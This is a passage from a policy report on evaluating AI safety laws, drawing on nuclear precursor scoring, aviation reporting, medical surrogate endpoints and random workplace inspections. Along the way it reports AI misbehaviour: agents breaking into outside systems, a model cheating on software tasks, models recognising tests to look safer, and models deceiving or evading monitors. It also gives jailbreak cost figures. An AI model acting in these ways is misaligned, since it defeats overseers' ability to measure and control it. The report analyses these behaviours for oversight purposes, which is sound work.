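| 1990s | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000 to mid-2024 | 1 | 0.006 |

The sum is a rough estimate of how many core-damage accidents such events would cause on average. For 1972–1979 it is 0.96, and one accident occurred. This agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since two events account for 0.7 of the sum.

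American power reactors had no core-damage accident in either the 1980s or the 1990s, so a count of accidents would show no difference between those decades. Precursors, however, fell from 12 in the 1980s to 3 in the 1990s. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time. Safety plan laws currently lack this kind of evidence. The counts don't establish which policy caused the decline, because new rules after Three Mile Island, better equipment and more experienced operators all arrived during the same years. The NRC has also changed its screening criteria over time.

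The agency sometimes reads too much into the figures. Its report for 2024 finds no increasing trend over the past decade and concludes that the industry's risk management and the agency's oversight are effective. But the lack of an increase is also compatible with oversight that makes no difference. The number of precursors can also be a poor guide to total risk. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the risk, so halving the number of other precursors would not have changed the total very much.

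### Where the scores can go wrong

A score depends on the assumptions in the model that produces it. For Davis-Besse, analysts had to ask experts to estimate how large the cavity had been a year before anyone saw it. They couldn't calculate a normal uncertainty range, so they varied the assumptions. The score ranged from about five in a thousand to nearly one in ten, depending on how they modeled the sump. Every score was far above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the classification is much more reliable than the exact number.

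The NRC's plant models also leave out some causes of accidents. The highest score in the NRC's list, 0.4, is for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which an engineer started by using a candle to check for air leaks. Yet in 2024 most of the models still didn't include internal fires or floods. Analysts try to compensate by judging those risks separately. The program leaves out security events altogether, which would be a serious omission for AI, where theft of model weights is one of the main concerns.

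It is also hard to decide how much credit to give to improvisation. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the NRC, argues that the ad hoc repairs that can save a plant are far from guaranteed, since workers may depend on spare parts that no rule requires the plant to stock. Similarly, if an AI company stops an incident because one engineer happened to look at the right log, that luck should not count as a safeguard.

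Another concern is that the NRC itself calculates an indicator that Congress uses to judge it. The agency's commissioners partly addressed this in 1998 by saying that the program should stay independent of the staff who license plants. The NRC also publishes its detailed analyses, so critics can check the assumptions.

### Ranking AI near misses without a probability

An AI near miss could be ranked by how many safeguards failed and how many were left. This would complement a scale based on what the model reached, such as the four levels proposed earlier for the Hugging Face intrusion. In that case, some safeguards were off, the test environment failed, and a monitoring alert didn't lead staff to stop the test. A reporting form could record each safeguard that should have prevented the event and whether it worked, failed, was off or was never triggered.

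No accepted model can turn such a rank into a probability of catastrophe, partly because safeguards differ in strength. Suppose three of four safeguards fail in each of two incidents. If the last safeguard has a 1% chance of failing in the first incident and a 50% chance in the second, the second is 50 times as likely to end in disaster, but both get the same rank.

Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. All three will miss about one dangerous action in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they miss the same actions. Nuclear engineers face this problem too, for example when bad fuel disables both generators. Unlike a generator, an AI model may look for ways to evade its monitors, and if it learns to deceive one, it may be able to deceive the others.

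Failure data on AI safeguards would go out of date quickly. A valve that failed 1% of the time last year will probably fail about as often this year, but a test environment that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. Researchers also don't agree on the sequences of events through which an AI system could cause a catastrophe, so they couldn't draw a complete event tree even with perfect data on each safeguard.

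These problems are a reason to be careful with scores, but not to delay collecting the data. The NRC's first major precursor report came out in 1982 and covered events from 1969 to 1979. Analysts could score those events because plants had kept records of them. In one, at Davis-Besse in September 1977, a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island. If AI companies record which safeguards failed and keep the logs, researchers in ten years may be able to score today's incidents with better risk models.

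### Separate channels for learning and enforcement

ASRS works partly because the people who read its reports can't punish anyone. Nuclear plants have no choice about reporting, which is part of why their program works. One system can't easily have both advantages. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared incident reporting in nine American industries. They found that systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because the two goals favor opposite designs, and suggested that AI might need several systems.

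*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, endorses an argument that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation does. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. By contrast, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a national security matter, like nuclear power, and proposes making reporting a legal duty.

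The main dispute is over whether near-miss reporting should be voluntary or required by law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wants most near misses reported through voluntary channels. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad legal duties would overwhelm officials with reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no figures.

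The forum has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its worry about candor is reasonable, and the history of ASRS supports it. Its conclusion is less convincing, because if companies reported near misses only to each other, the state could not count them or tell whether they were becoming more common. Nuclear plants have been reporting failures under a legal duty for decades, and the NRC uses a checklist to screen out 85% of the reports before detailed analysis.

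### Proposals for an AI near-miss system

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' AI policies, includes a criterion for whether incident reporting explicitly covers near misses.

The most detailed recent proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. A coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft for comment in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that accesses an outside system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after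 its operator suspects a problem. They would also report certain near misses. The deadlines are:

- as soon as possible: a warning to the affected organizations
- four business days: a confidential report to SAFE
- 30 days: a public preliminary report, where appropriate
- 90 days: an update on the fix.

The draft adds that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an event counts even if the model or its operator believed the target was simulated. This is a much clearer trigger than the one in SB 53, and it would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Members would also preserve prompts, the agent's permissions, and records of its actions, which later analysts would need in order to work out which safeguards had failed.

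Unlike ASRS, SAFE offers no legal protection to a company that discloses something damaging. It would also admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers", so the state might not get data for evaluation. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot's critique of the draft, warns that companies could withhold lessons to avoid embarrassment, and notes that ASRS keeps reports confidential but opens its database and newsletter to every pilot.

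The most important difference between ASRS and SAFE may be who reports. Individual pilots and mechanics write to ASRS, sometimes about things their employer would rather not discuss, whereas SAFE is mainly for organizations. An earlier proposal for a voluntary federal hub, ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), is closer to ASRS because it would let contributors reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Reports from people are also useful because automated monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

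California could combine the two approaches. The law would require companies to send the state a few facts about every event that meets a clear trigger, along with their hours of agent operation. Engineers could also send confidential accounts to a body with no enforcement power, such as a university. SB 53's external whistleblower reports go to state or federal authorities, which suits serious wrongdoing but may discourage an engineer who only wants to describe a mistake.

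The state could also copy the FAA's waiver. A company that inadvertently broke its own safety plan and reported this within ten days would avoid a fine, unless it had done the same thing in the past five years. A confidential report would not replace a mandatory one, just as a pilot can't use ASRS to avoid an accident investigation. Because there are few frontier developers, removing names wouldn't always hide the source, so the body might have to delay publishing some lessons or combine them with others.

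Two channels would also allow a check on under-reporting. Suppose the state receives reports of 40 events and the confidential body receives reports of 30, 20 of them reported to both. The state has then received two-thirds of the events that the confidential body knows about. If the state receives the same share of all events, the true total is about 60 (40 divided by two-thirds). This estimate assumes that an event reported through one channel is no more likely than any other to be reported through the second, which is doubtful because a dramatic event will probably reach both. It would still be better than assuming that the state had received reports of every event. Staff would have to match the two sets of reports before destroying the names, so the law would need to allow for this from the start.

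## Which AI measurements could stand in for catastrophic harm

Evaluators can't yet estimate the probability of catastrophe from an AI near miss, the way nuclear engineers can for reactors, so they may look for a surrogate outcome instead. Possible surrogates include how well a company guards its model weights and how often its agents break rules in tests. Medicine has used surrogates for decades, sometimes with alarming results.

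### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, badly timed heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did in the late 1980s.

Researchers recruited survivors with at least six extra heartbeats an hour and first checked whether one of three drugs suppressed the extra beats. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, a drug did so in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned only those 1,727 to receive either the drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate in everyone whose survival the researchers went on to compare.

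After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991), a medical digest. At the placebo group's rate, about 26 of the treated patients would have died, so the drugs probably caused about 37 deaths. Because the drugs had corrected these patients' heartbeats, researchers who recorded only heartbeats would have concluded that the drugs were a success.

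*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Evidence about a surrogate applies to a particular treatment and kind of patient. Similarly, an AI measurement that predicts misuse by criminals may be useless for predicting whether a company will lose control of its own agents.

### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate index

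In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal conditions for a good surrogate. He wanted it to "yield unambiguous information" about a treatment's effect on the real outcome, according to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of surrogate methods. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, summarize the conditions, which in plain words are roughly:

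- The surrogate affects the real outcome.
- When a treatment changes the surrogate, the average outcome changes too.
- Two patients with the same surrogate value have the same prospects, whether or not they received the treatment.

The heart drugs did not meet the condition about equal prospects. Treated patients had fewer extra beats but died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

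A safety plan law could have side effects too. Suppose a law requires companies to make their misuse safeguards harder to defeat. One company hires more people to do this, while another moves engineers to this work from the team that monitors its AI agents. Their safeguards end up equally strong, but the second company is now more likely to miss an agent that breaks into someone else's server. An evaluator who looked only at the safeguards would conclude that both companies had become safer.

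A single measure rarely captures everything that a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes will help more children graduate, but the children are only eight years old. An experiment shows that smaller classes raise math scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. Older records of other students show that each extra point in math goes with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

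predicted effect = 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points

The prediction is reliable only if the experiment compares similar groups of children, the scores capture every way class size affects graduation, and the link between scores and graduation in the old records still holds.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later results. Using eighteen months of data, they came close to Riverside's actual results over nine years.

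### Why nobody can fully validate an AI surrogate

Someone evaluating an AI law would need the equivalent of the 0.4 and 0.3 in the school example, such as how much the chance of a catastrophe falls when a safeguard becomes twice as expensive to defeat. Nobody has the data to estimate this. Every company in today's records has zero catastrophes, so a regression on those records would set every coefficient to zero, and the index would show no law reducing the risk, whatever the law did.

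The condition about equal prospects also cannot be checked. Athey and colleagues point out that it has no testable implications if researchers never observe the treatment and the final outcome together. Evaluators can observe which companies a safety plan law covers, but there is no catastrophe to link to that coverage.

In medicine, validating a surrogate well takes an enormous amount of data. Manyara and colleagues cite blood pressure as a strong example. An analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants showed that larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Many surrogates are much less reliable. In a review of cancer trials, treatment effects on 52% of the surrogates correlated poorly with effects on survival, and only 23% had a high correlation. Researchers could find this out because they had records of many deaths.

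Businesses can validate a surrogate by waiting for the outcome it is meant to predict. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares predictions of a company's 18-month revenue with the revenue it earned, and finds that the estimated effects matched closely after the first month. Evaluators would have to wait for catastrophes to validate an AI surrogate in the same way.

Without such a check, officials could misjudge a law's long-term effect by assuming a simple conversion from its short-term effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies use short-term measures, describes people who treat the short-term effect on a metric as the long-term effect, sometimes after multiplying it by a conversion factor. An official who said that catastrophic risk had halved because incidents had halved would be doing this with a conversion factor of one. Such a conversion can get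 the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a "surrogate paradox" in which a change makes users more active in the short term but leads more of them to leave in the long term.

Evaluators could still check whether test results predict near misses, because AI near misses do happen. If companies whose agents break fewer rules in tests later had fewer unauthorized intrusions per million agent-hours, that would be good evidence that the tests predict near misses. It wouldn't establish that fewer near misses mean a lower risk of catastrophe, but a measurement that can't predict near misses probably shouldn't influence legislation.

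### Four tests for an AI indicator

Since full validation is impossible, legislators need a cheaper way to reject bad indicators. An indicator seems worth using if it meets four tests:

- It lies on a plausible path to catastrophic harm.
- The law could change it.
- It means the same thing across companies and years.
- A company would find it hard to improve the indicator without becoming safer.

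The indicators also differ in what they measure. Compliance indicators measure whether a company does what the law and its own plan require. Safeguard indicators measure how hard it is for something to go wrong, or how quickly the company notices when it does. Hazard indicators measure how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed.

### Indicators of compliance

The most natural indicator for a safety plan law is adherence, the share of its published commitments that a company keeps. Public evidence about adherence comes mostly from the companies themselves. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. The Chinese company Z.ai had not published a framework.

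Adherence is a flawed measure because companies write their own commitments. Suppose a company makes 40 commitments and meets 36, an adherence rate of 90%. The next year it deletes the four it broke and again meets the other 36, so its rate rises to 100% even though its conduct hasn't changed.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities when a model exceeds the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk, so failing to notify them would not break a written commitment.

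Comparing companies is hard for the same reason. METR found that only eight of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 included conditions for halting development, and that most relied little on numerical benchmarks. If a company promises to act when a model gives someone "meaningful" help in making a weapon, it can usually argue that it kept the promise.

Adherence would be more useful if reported as three counts: commitments kept, broken, and removed or weakened since the previous version. SB 53 already requires companies to publish revised frameworks and the reasons for the revisions, so outsiders can count the commitments removed or weakened. They would need an audit to reliably count those kept or broken.

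Grades from outside experts avoid relying on companies to assess themselves. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Google DeepMind ranked third on the quality of its framework but first among the survey's respondents on reported implementation, so an evaluator who used only one of these measures could be misled.

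Grades are reasonably good for comparing companies at one time but worse for tracking a law's effects over several years. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in winter 2025 to C in summer 2026. Its summer score was 2.28, just below the apparent C+ cutoff of 2.3. The institute had also added two indicators since winter, on safety incidents and military use, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. A grade can therefore change because the index or the reviewers' opinions changed. Companies can also improve their framework grade by hiring someone to write a better framework.

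The staff and computing power a company devotes to safety would show whether it is spending money on its plan, but there is very little public data on either. The institute asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes.

Even complete figures would be easy to manipulate, because a company could reclassify the engineers who filter offensive content as safety researchers. The institute tried to prevent this by asking companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research and to count each person only once. A statute would need similar definitions, and it would need to require both totals and shares. If a company grows from 1,000 to 5,000 employees while its safety staff grows from 100 to 250, the safety share falls from 10% to 5% even though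 the team has more than doubled. Spending is also only an input to safety, since those 250 people may work on the wrong problems.

### Indicators of safeguard strength

Most AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and add filters that block dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a way to get around these protections. The time an expert needs to find one is a useful measure of how strong the protections are.

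In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested the models under identical conditions and found no universal jailbreak (one method that works on many requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24. If all of the cost were labor at $200 an hour, $14,000 would buy 70 hours of an expert's time and $24 would buy about seven minutes.

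This may be the best current indicator. Misuse is one of the main paths to catastrophe, the law could require stronger safeguards, and a company can't easily raise an attacker's costs without making attacks harder. But the figure for the two strongest models is only a lower limit, because the testers failed to break them. If next year's testers spend twice as much and fail again, the published figure could double without any change in the safeguards.

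Averages are especially misleading here, because an attacker can choose the model that is cheapest to jailbreak. Suppose four equally capable models cost $14,000, $14,000, $300 and $24 to jailbreak. If a law leads the companies behind the two $14,000 models to double that cost, the average rises from about $7,100 to about $14,100, but an attacker can still pay $24. A state should report the lowest cost among sufficiently capable models as well as each company's result. The lowest cost may come from a model outside the law's reach, such as one that people can download and modify.

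The security of model weights is an indicator with a strong connection to harm, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. METR found that 11 of the 12 frameworks it reviewed covered weight security, but there appears to be no public measurement of how secure each company's weights are.

Outside testers could measure how well a company protects its model weights by trying to steal a harmless file stored with the same protections. They could record how far they got, how long it took, and when the company noticed. A questionnaire would be cheaper, but a company can truthfully answer that it has a security policy even if employees ignore it. Detailed results would help thieves, so companies would probably have to send them confidentially to the state, which could publish how many companies met a given standard.

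The remaining safeguard indicators depend on real incidents. Besides time to detection, evaluators could track time to disclosure, which is how long a company takes to tell the state or the public. Shorter times give people a better chance to contain the damage.

The measured delay before disclosure depends heavily on the start date. OpenAI announced its role 12 days after the Hugging Face intrusion began, but published its full account 106 days after the earliest unauthorized agent message that it found. A law should define the start as the first unauthorized action that investigators can identify, and companies should report the dates of detection and disclosure separately.

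Detection times also leave out the incidents that a company never finds. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents. Company A finds ten of them after one day and misses the rest. Company B also finds ten after one day, and it finds the other ten after 60 days. A's median detection time is one day and B's is 30.5 days, so B looks much worse even though it found ten more incidents. Evaluators should therefore read detection times alongside an estimate of how many incidents each company misses.

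The share of incidents that outsiders find first is one rough measure of how well a company monitors its AI agents. A high share probably means the monitoring isn't working well. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, whereas Anthropic found its three cases by searching old logs. No official count covers the industry, and a single company would have too few serious cases for a precise figure. If outsiders found one of a company's four incidents in a year, the share would be 25%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 81%.

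A company could also lower the share by reporting hundreds of trivial incidents that its own staff found. A regulator could prevent this by counting only incidents in which a model reached an outside system, because outsiders have some chance of noticing those. Pooling data from several years or companies would make the estimated share more precise.

### Indicators of hazard and the problem of test recognition

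An improper-action rate is the share of test runs in which a model does something it shouldn't. For example, testers might ask an agent to fix a program and see whether it uses a password that it can find but isn't allowed to use. If it uses the password in 20 of 1,000 runs, the rate is 2%.

Models differ considerably on such tests. AISN's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue, reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting misbehavior. Hazard and safeguards need separate indicators because, as in this case, a model can misbehave more while the company's monitoring seems to work. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (December 2026)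 also reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with models whose weights are public doing worst.

These tests measure something close to the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, and testers can run thousands of them in a week. But a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. In December, OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. Some models may also get better at evading oversight in general.

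A simple model shows how much test recognition could distort a trend. Assume that an AI behaves perfectly when it recognizes a test and behaves as it would in real use otherwise:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

Year 1: 2% × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8%

Year 2: 3% × (1 − 0.6) = 1.2%

The true rate of improper actions rose by half, but the measured rate fell by a third. An evaluator who trusted the tests would conclude that the law had made the models safer when they had become more dangerous.

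Evaluators could correct the measured rate if they knew what share of tests the model recognized. In year 2, dividing 1.2% by 0.4, the share it didn't recognize, gives the true rate of 3%. But researchers have to infer recognition from signs, such as the model mentioning in its reasoning that a task looks artificial, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The unrecognized tests may also differ from the recognized ones, perhaps because they involve more ordinary work.

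A better check is to compare tests with real use. If improper actions fall by half in tests but stay the same per million agent-hours in a random sample of company logs, the tests probably no longer reflect how models behave in real use. Testers can also copy real tasks, including their messy files and irrelevant emails, to make tests harder for models to recognize. This will probably help for a while, but it may not keep working as models improve.

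Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can plan a cyberattack, can also depend on how much access testers have. Testers learn most from a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI gave some outside testers a version that hadn't been trained to refuse such requests, while Google DeepMind turned off filters relevant to each tester's subject. If a model scores lower because testers had less access to it, the lower score doesn't mean the model is less hazardous.

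The table compares the eight candidates. The ratings are judgments, and several would improve if outsiders collected the data.

| Indicator | Latest public evidence | On a path to harm? | Could the law move it? | Comparable? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to frameworks (compliance) | From "in progress" to "fully implemented", as companies report it | Partly | Yes | No | No |
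| Grades of frameworks (compliance) | B- to F | Weakly | Yes | Across companies, less so across years | No |
| Safety staff and computing (compliance) | One company gave a number, "10+" staff | Weakly | Yes | No | No |
| Expert time to defeat misuse safeguards (safeguard) | From $24 to more than $14,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same testers and budget | Mostly |
| Security of model weights (safeguard) | No measured values | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes, if outsiders test it |
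| Time to detection and disclosure (safeguard) | 12 to 106 days for OpenAI, depending on the starting date | Yes | Yes | Only with standard dates | Partly |
| Share of incidents found by outsiders (safeguard) | No official count | Partly | Yes | Only when pooled | Partly |
| Improper actions in tests (hazard) | Large differences between models | Yes | Partly | Within one version of a test | Less and less |

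### Tests that expire and models that improve

AI tests also become obsolete quickly. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that models had increasingly saturated capability benchmarks, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A safety test can fail in the same way if every company reaches 0% improper actions, or if the questions end up in training data. But replacing a test interrupts the series of scores that an evaluator needs to measure a trend.

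Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when shoppers stop buying the products in a price index. They can compare the old and new baskets in an overlapping period and link the two series. An AI regulator could run the old and new tests on the same models for one year:

| Year | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | Not yet available |
| 2028 | 2% | 6% |
| 2029 | Retired | 4.5% |

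The overlap in 2028 shows that the new test is harder. Without the overlap, the rate would appear to have risen from 2% to 4.5%. The rate fell by half in the first year and by a quarter in the second, so the linked rate in 2029 is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of its 2027 level. This calculation assumes that the two tests measure the same tendency, which evaluators could check by comparing how the tests rank the models. Companies would also have to keep their old models available long enough for testers to run the new test on them.

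Better safeguards may still fail to compensate for more capable models. Consider a year in which criminals make 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack:

useful answers = attempts × share that get past safeguards × share in which the model can help

Year 1: 1,000 × 2% × 5% = 1

Year 2: 1,000 × 1% × 30% = 3

A model's safeguards could become twice as effective while the number of criminals who get useful help from it triples, because the model has become more capable. Something like this may already be happening in cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks, some for $50 or less per run. Safeguards that were adequate for a weaker model may not be adequate for a model with these abilities.

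A safety plan law doesn't aim to stop models from becoming more capable, so it would be unfair to blame it for the whole increase. But evaluators should determine separately whether the law improved safeguards and whether safeguards improved enough to keep up with the hazard. In the example above, the law might have improved safeguards, but they clearly didn't keep up.

Once officials use an indicator to judge companies, the companies will try harder to improve it, and not always in the way legislators intended. A company that knows the exact test can train its model on similar questions. Models can also exploit a test themselves, and Bengio and colleagues found that this has become more common. A regulator could keep several unpublished tests, choose among them at random, and publish each one after retiring it so that critics can inspect it. The regulator should probably avoid fining companies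 for a bad score, at least at first, because a fine would give them a reason to optimize for the test. It should instead penalize companies for refusing the test or falsifying the results.

### What a statute should name and what an agency should update

Legislators should require companies by law to report the facts that are likely to mean the same thing in ten years. These include each version of a company's framework, the commitments it removed, when an incident began, when the company detected and disclosed it, and who found it first. Legislators can define a date or a person without knowing anything about future models. They could also define safety staff and require companies to report how many they have, but the other facts seem more valuable.

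The statute should also require independent tests of misuse safeguards, weight security and agent behavior, without naming specific tests. An agency could then decide which tests to use, how much money to give the simulated attackers, and what counts as an improper action. If SB 53 had named the best test of 2025, companies might still be preparing for it in 2030. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for safeguards based on defenses used by peer developers. An agency could adopt a similar standard and raise it as defenses improve. SB 53 gives Cal OES almost no power to write such rules, so legislators would have to grant that power.

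An agency that can replace tests could quietly choose easier ones to make itself or the industry look successful. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, run the old and new tests together for a year, and keep the old test if it misses the deadline for a replacement. Fixed definitions in the statute would be harder to manipulate, but they could keep a test in use after it stops working.

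AI evaluators should report each of the eight indicators separately, even if legislators want a single number. A state could average the indicators into an index, but nobody knows how much each should count, and an improvement in documents could hide a decline in the security of model weights. Manyara and colleagues likewise recommend that medical trials which use a surrogate in a combined outcome report the effect on every component. AI evaluators should also state which harm each indicator stands in for and what evidence connects the two. Medical trials haven't always done this; in a review of trials from 2005 and 2006, only 37 of the 109 reports that relied on a surrogate discussed whether it was valid.

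Unvalidated indicators are more useful for detecting that a law has failed than for proving that it has worked. Manyara and colleagues describe one approach to validating surrogates, which requires that a treatment can affect the real outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. No single AI indicator meets that requirement, but a broad set of them might come close. If a law has not changed what companies test, how well they protect their model weights, how hard their safeguards are to defeat or how quickly they notice incidents, it is hard to see how it could have made a catastrophe much less likely.

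Indicators that stay flat might have worsened without the law, but legislators could still decide in advance what result would worry them. For example, a statute could require a public hearing if, after three years, serious incidents still take as long to detect and the weakest safeguards among covered companies are still as easy to defeat.

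## Random inspections in California workplaces and staggered start dates for AI laws

A good indicator can show that companies became safer after a law took effect, but evaluators need a comparison group to tell whether the law was the reason. Regulators rarely create one. California's workplace safety agency did so by accident in the 1990s, when it began randomly choosing some of the workplaces it inspected.

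### An experiment that nobody planned

Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, usually sends inspectors to workplaces with recent accidents or complaints. In 1993, the state also required it to inspect some workplaces at random. According to *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012), a Harvard Business School press release, the purpose was to improve compliance rather than to evaluate inspections.

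A similar rule in the state's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, resembles a safety plan law. Cal/OSHA may direct employers in dangerous industries to write a plan for reducing injuries. If the plan is acceptable, the agency may move the employer to a secondary list and inspect it only at random. Employers who don't submit an acceptable plan go on a primary list, and the agency must inspect all of them.

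Random inspections were valuable to researchers because the usual comparisons are misleading. Inspected workplaces often have more injuries than others, but only because inspectors choose dangerous places. Comparing workplaces before and after an inspection makes inspections look more effective than they are. Harvard's Michael Toffel explained to Blanding (2012), in *OSHA Inspections*, that companies usually improve the year after a bad one even if no inspector comes.

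The injury records could also be misleading. Inspectors often find that a company's injury log is incomplete and order the company to keep a better one, so recorded injuries can rise while actual injuries fall. In the late 1980s, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. The first fines for failing to report AI incidents could similarly increase the number of incidents reported.

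*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) counted workers' compensation claims instead of using companies' injury logs. An inspection gives companies no new reason to record those claims differently. Evaluators of AI laws would want a similarly independent source, such as reports from the organizations whose systems AI agents break into.

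The researchers studied 409 companies that Cal/OSHA had randomly chosen for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Each was in a high-hazard industry and had only one site, so it was clear which workplace an injury claim came from. They matched each company with one from the same industry and region that had not had a random inspection. If several companies qualified, they chose the one closest in number of employees. They compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups.

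Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected companies relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and injury costs fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). Both intervals are wide, so the study is much better evidence that inspections helped than of how much they helped. Levine (2012) added in testimony to Congress that the decline seemed to last at least five years.

The study also looked for harm to businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Employment was 2.7% higher at the inspected companies, with an interval from 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher, so large job losses seem unlikely. The result for sales is less informative because its interval runs from 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher.

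Levine acknowledged that the study covered one agency and only small companies in dangerous industries. The study also couldn't measure deterrence. If the possibility of a random inspection made every company in California more careful, the companies in the comparison group became safer too, and the study underestimated the inspection program's effect.

The US Department of Labor reviewed the paper and noted that the researchers didn't have the list of companies from which Cal/OSHA had made its random choices, so they had to use similar companies as a comparison group. Some companies in that group might have been chosen but never visited, since inspectors had some discretion. The department therefore classified the study as nonexperimental and rated its evidence "moderate", although it found that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections. If Cal/OSHA had saved the list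 for each draw, the researchers could have compared the companies it chose with the others on the same list.

Poor records also slowed the work. The inspection data arrived on a type of magnetic tape that the researchers had never seen, and they spent five years extracting the data and matching them to other databases. An AI regulator that randomly selects companies to inspect should save the list of candidates, the result of each draw and which companies it actually inspected, in a format that people can still open ten years later.

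### The federal lottery

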